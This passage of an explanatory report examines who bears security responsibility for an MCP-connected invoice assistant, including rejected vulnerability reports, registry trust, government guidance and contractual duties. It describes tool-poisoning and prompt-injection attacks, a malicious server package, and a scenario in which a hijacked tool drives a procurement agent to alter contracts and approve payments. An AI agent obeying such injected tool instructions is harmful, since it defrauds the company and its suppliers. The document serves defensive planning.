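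Five parties therefore share the work of making the invoice assistant safe: the protocol's maintainers, the makers of agent frameworks, model providers, server authors, and the company that connects everything. The company has to do whatever the other four leave out, so it needs to know what they have declined to do.

### What maintainers, model providers and server authors take on

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) accept responsibility for flaws in the specification and the official software development kits. Their *Security Policy* treats problems such as bypassed logins, leaked tokens and one customer's access to another's data as vulnerabilities. When a flaw affects several kits, the maintainers coordinate the fixes so that publishing one fix doesn't leave the other kits exposed. They do not protect a host from a malicious local server, because such a server can already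 run any code on the user's machine. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced rights has to enforce that restriction themselves.

The specification has binding rules for logins. Since July 2026, for example, clients must check the issuer's name whenever a login reply includes it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. But no mandatory rule covers how software handles tool descriptions, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. Mohiuddin, who reported the request-forgery flaws at Google and JPMorgan, argues that the specification contains no binding security requirements at all. That claim appears in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body. It is too broad, given the login rules, but closer to the truth for tool descriptions.

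Model providers train their models to resist injected instructions, and some publish test results, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no provider guarantees this resistance by contract. A model update could suddenly change the assistant's resistance, and none of the frameworks they tested would detect the change.

Server authors are responsible for their own code, and some state the limits of that responsibility. HashiCorp's Vault software stores passwords and keys. The company's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists changed tool descriptions and interference from other connected servers as risks, but excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model.

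### Five vulnerability reports, all rejected

Before publishing their study of poisoned tools, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations. All five came back rejected.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's official software kit | Tools that change after approval | The host should review tool calls; a notice of changes can't protect anyone if the attacker controls it |
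| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass data on exactly as it arrives and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" |
| LangChain | Tool inputs that skip the check against the schema | The software is "functioning as intended" |
| Microsoft, for its framework AutoGen | Tool definitions that change | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
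| deepset, for its framework Haystack | Tool poisoning | Haystack trusts the servers in its configuration by design; users should vet them like any other outside API |

Deepset did promise to explain this assumption more clearly in its documentation. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), other researchers had a similar experience with the code editor Cursor, which acknowledged a report that its agent could confuse one tool with another but classed the problem as a functional issue.

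Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that every layer, from the protocol to the model provider, passes responsibility to the next. Their evidence covers only part of that chain, because they sent no report to a model provider. They also interpret LangChain's replies as leaving validation to model providers, although LangChain names no one in the words they quote.

The recipients have a good case on tool descriptions, because a library that carries messages between servers and a model can't identify which instructions a company wants. The accounting server's description, for example, includes an instruction to find the supplier first, and a library that removed it would make the assistant less reliable. Libraries for downloading web pages don't check them for deceptive content either. The maintainers of MCP's kit are also right about notices of tool changes, since a malicious server can change a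 tool without sending one.

The same argument doesn't justify skipping the schema check, because code can check whether an amount is a number without judging anyone's intentions. An honest server should check its inputs anyway, so the missing check may do no harm by itself. But a developer who relies on the framework to do it has less protection than they expect.

Detecting a changed definition doesn't require judgement either. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that compares each tool's schema with an earlier version, rates how serious any change is, and scans what servers return. If one of its components fails, the gateway must refuse the call. Microsoft therefore seems to agree that these checks are needed, but puts them in a gateway instead of the framework. This is a sensible design as long as people who build agents with AutoGen know that they need a gateway too.

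### Can a company trust a server because someone installed it?

Microsoft and deepset both assume that whoever configures an agent has chosen trustworthy servers. That assumption is reasonable for the accounting server, whose vendor the invoice company knows and pays, but much less reasonable for a currency converter that an employee found in a public list.

MCP's official registry checks who publishes a server, but not what the server does. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a server's name must contain a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls. A stranger therefore could not register a server under Postmark's domain, but could still try a name such as `io.github.stranger/postmark-mcp`. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries. Yet npm hosted the malicious `postmark-mcp` package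 until the package's developer deleted it.

Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam but leave servers with known vulnerabilities in place. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) offer the registry "as is", with no guarantee of safety.

The maintainers intend host applications to use marketplaces rather than the registry, and a marketplace may run more checks. Anthropic's terms for its software directories require developers to maintain its security standards and accept vulnerability reports. Anthropic may test a listed server at any time, but accepts no duty to monitor it. A listing is useful evidence of who published a server, but the company using the server still has to decide whether to trust it.

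A currency converter's server can influence how the model uses the accounting tools, so the company has to vet the converter with those tools in mind. Deepset's comparison with an outside API also leaves out this influence.

Even careful vetting may not reveal a vendor's mistakes. In May 2025, a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a maker of work-management software, exposed data across customer accounts and affected up to 1,000 companies. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists the case among real incidents. Customers could not have fixed the flaw themselves, but they could have limited the data the server held.

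### What official and industry guidance asks of companies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the strictest advice, which is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and consider whether a simpler solution would do. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the NSA, which announced it on 30 April 2026.

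Read literally, this advice rules out the invoice assistant's payment tool, and perhaps its access to supplier prices too. The agencies describe a case close to the invoice company's, in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent's identity appears on every action.

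But the joint guidance also covers high-stakes actions, which should need agreement from several agents and approval from a person. The NSA's sheet, published the following month, is explicitly for organisations that use MCP in high-stakes or production settings. The agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. The invoice company could follow their advice on phased deployment by starting with searches and drafts, then adding small payments that match a purchase order once the drafts have proved reliable.

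Editors from NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google worked on the paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The coalition approved the paper in January 2026, but it is still marked as a draft. It sorts almost forty threats into 12 categories and classes only seven of them as specific to MCP. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, is a shorter list of risks, including exposed credentials, permissions that grow over time, poisoned tools, missing logs and servers that nobody approved.

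The NSA, the joint guidance and the coalition agree that a company should give each agent as few rights as possible, isolate the software that runs tools, record every tool call, and keep a list of the servers or components it uses. They differ on two other points.

The joint guidance calls for human approval at important steps, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes the agencies' examples of serious errors, which include "deletion of critical records". The Coalition for Secure AI suggests settings that prevent ordinary users from switching off confirmation prompts, but warns that people tire of frequent prompts and that safety should not rely on prompts alone. The NSA criticises poor approval workflows, but none of its recommendations covers approval.

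The other is cryptography. The NSA proposes signing messages and giving them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them. MCP has no built-in way to do this, so the invoice company would need its vendor's cooperation. The coalition wants companies to verify signatures on server code and to run servers in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read. This would help against a dishonest hosting provider, but it would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, whose developer could have signed the malicious version and run it unaltered in a protected area.

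Researchers have tested some of this advice. Giving an agent fewer tools prevented most injections in one test, and sandboxing blocked most attacks on agents' own programs and credentials. Description scanners and human reviewers were less reliable. The experiments did not test signed messages or trusted execution environments. A company with limited time should therefore start with fewer tools and sandboxing, which are also among the cheaper measures.

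### Which of these texts are binding?

The invoice company does not have to follow any of the four guidance documents. The NSA provides its sheet without warranty. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that organisations "must" verify signatures and keep lists of approved servers, but its paper has no legal force and does not cover legal compliance. The MCP specification also uses "must", but for conditions of following the standard rather than legal requirements.

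Some governments set rules for their own agencies. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* extends the government's technical standard for AI to agents. The agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements whole AI lifecycle* covers human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions and documented accountability for autonomous decisions. The standard is written for public agencies, but a private company could adopt both ideas.

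General laws still apply when an agent does the work. If the supplier records include personal data, such as a sole trader's bank details, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company in the EU to protect that data.

The joint guidance advises companies to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. An internal policy can settle which manager has to act, but only a contract or the law can make a vendor pay for a mistake. The registry's terms and Anthropic's directory terms won't help much with this, since the registry comes with no promise of safety and Anthropic doesn't promise to monitor what it lists.

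The invoice company can settle responsibility in advance mainly through its contract with the accounting vendor. The contract should require notice before tool definitions change, give the company access to the server's logs, and set a deadline for reporting a breach. It should also state who bears the loss if the server pays an invoice twice or exposes one customer's data to another.

### Who does what at the invoice company

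The company can divide the remaining work among people it already employs.

| Duty | Person | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Vet servers | IT security manager | Confirm the publisher, review the code or question the vendor, and block servers not on the approved list |
| Set limits | Finance director | Decide the payment limits, the permitted email recipients and the actions that need approval |
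| Review changes | A named owner for each server | Compare new tool definitions with the approved ones before the host unblocks them |
| Approve payments | Clerk | Compare the payments on the approval list with their purchase orders |
| Stop the assistant | IT security manager, with a deputy | Revoke its tokens and disconnect its servers |
| Answer for a wrong payment | Finance director | Contact the bank and the supplier, recover the money and find the cause |

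In a small company one person may do several of these jobs, but neither the clerk who uses the assistant nor the assistant itself should be able to raise the assistant's limits. The joint guidance recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own rights.

The finance director can be answerable for wrong payments without having caused them. Suppose the accounting server loses a reply and, because it has no idempotency key, pays the paper supplier 1,840 euros twice. The finance director asks the supplier for a refund. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company has probably lost the money unless it can recover it from the server's vendor. To do that, the company needs a contract that covers duplicate payments and a log showing that the clerk approved only one.
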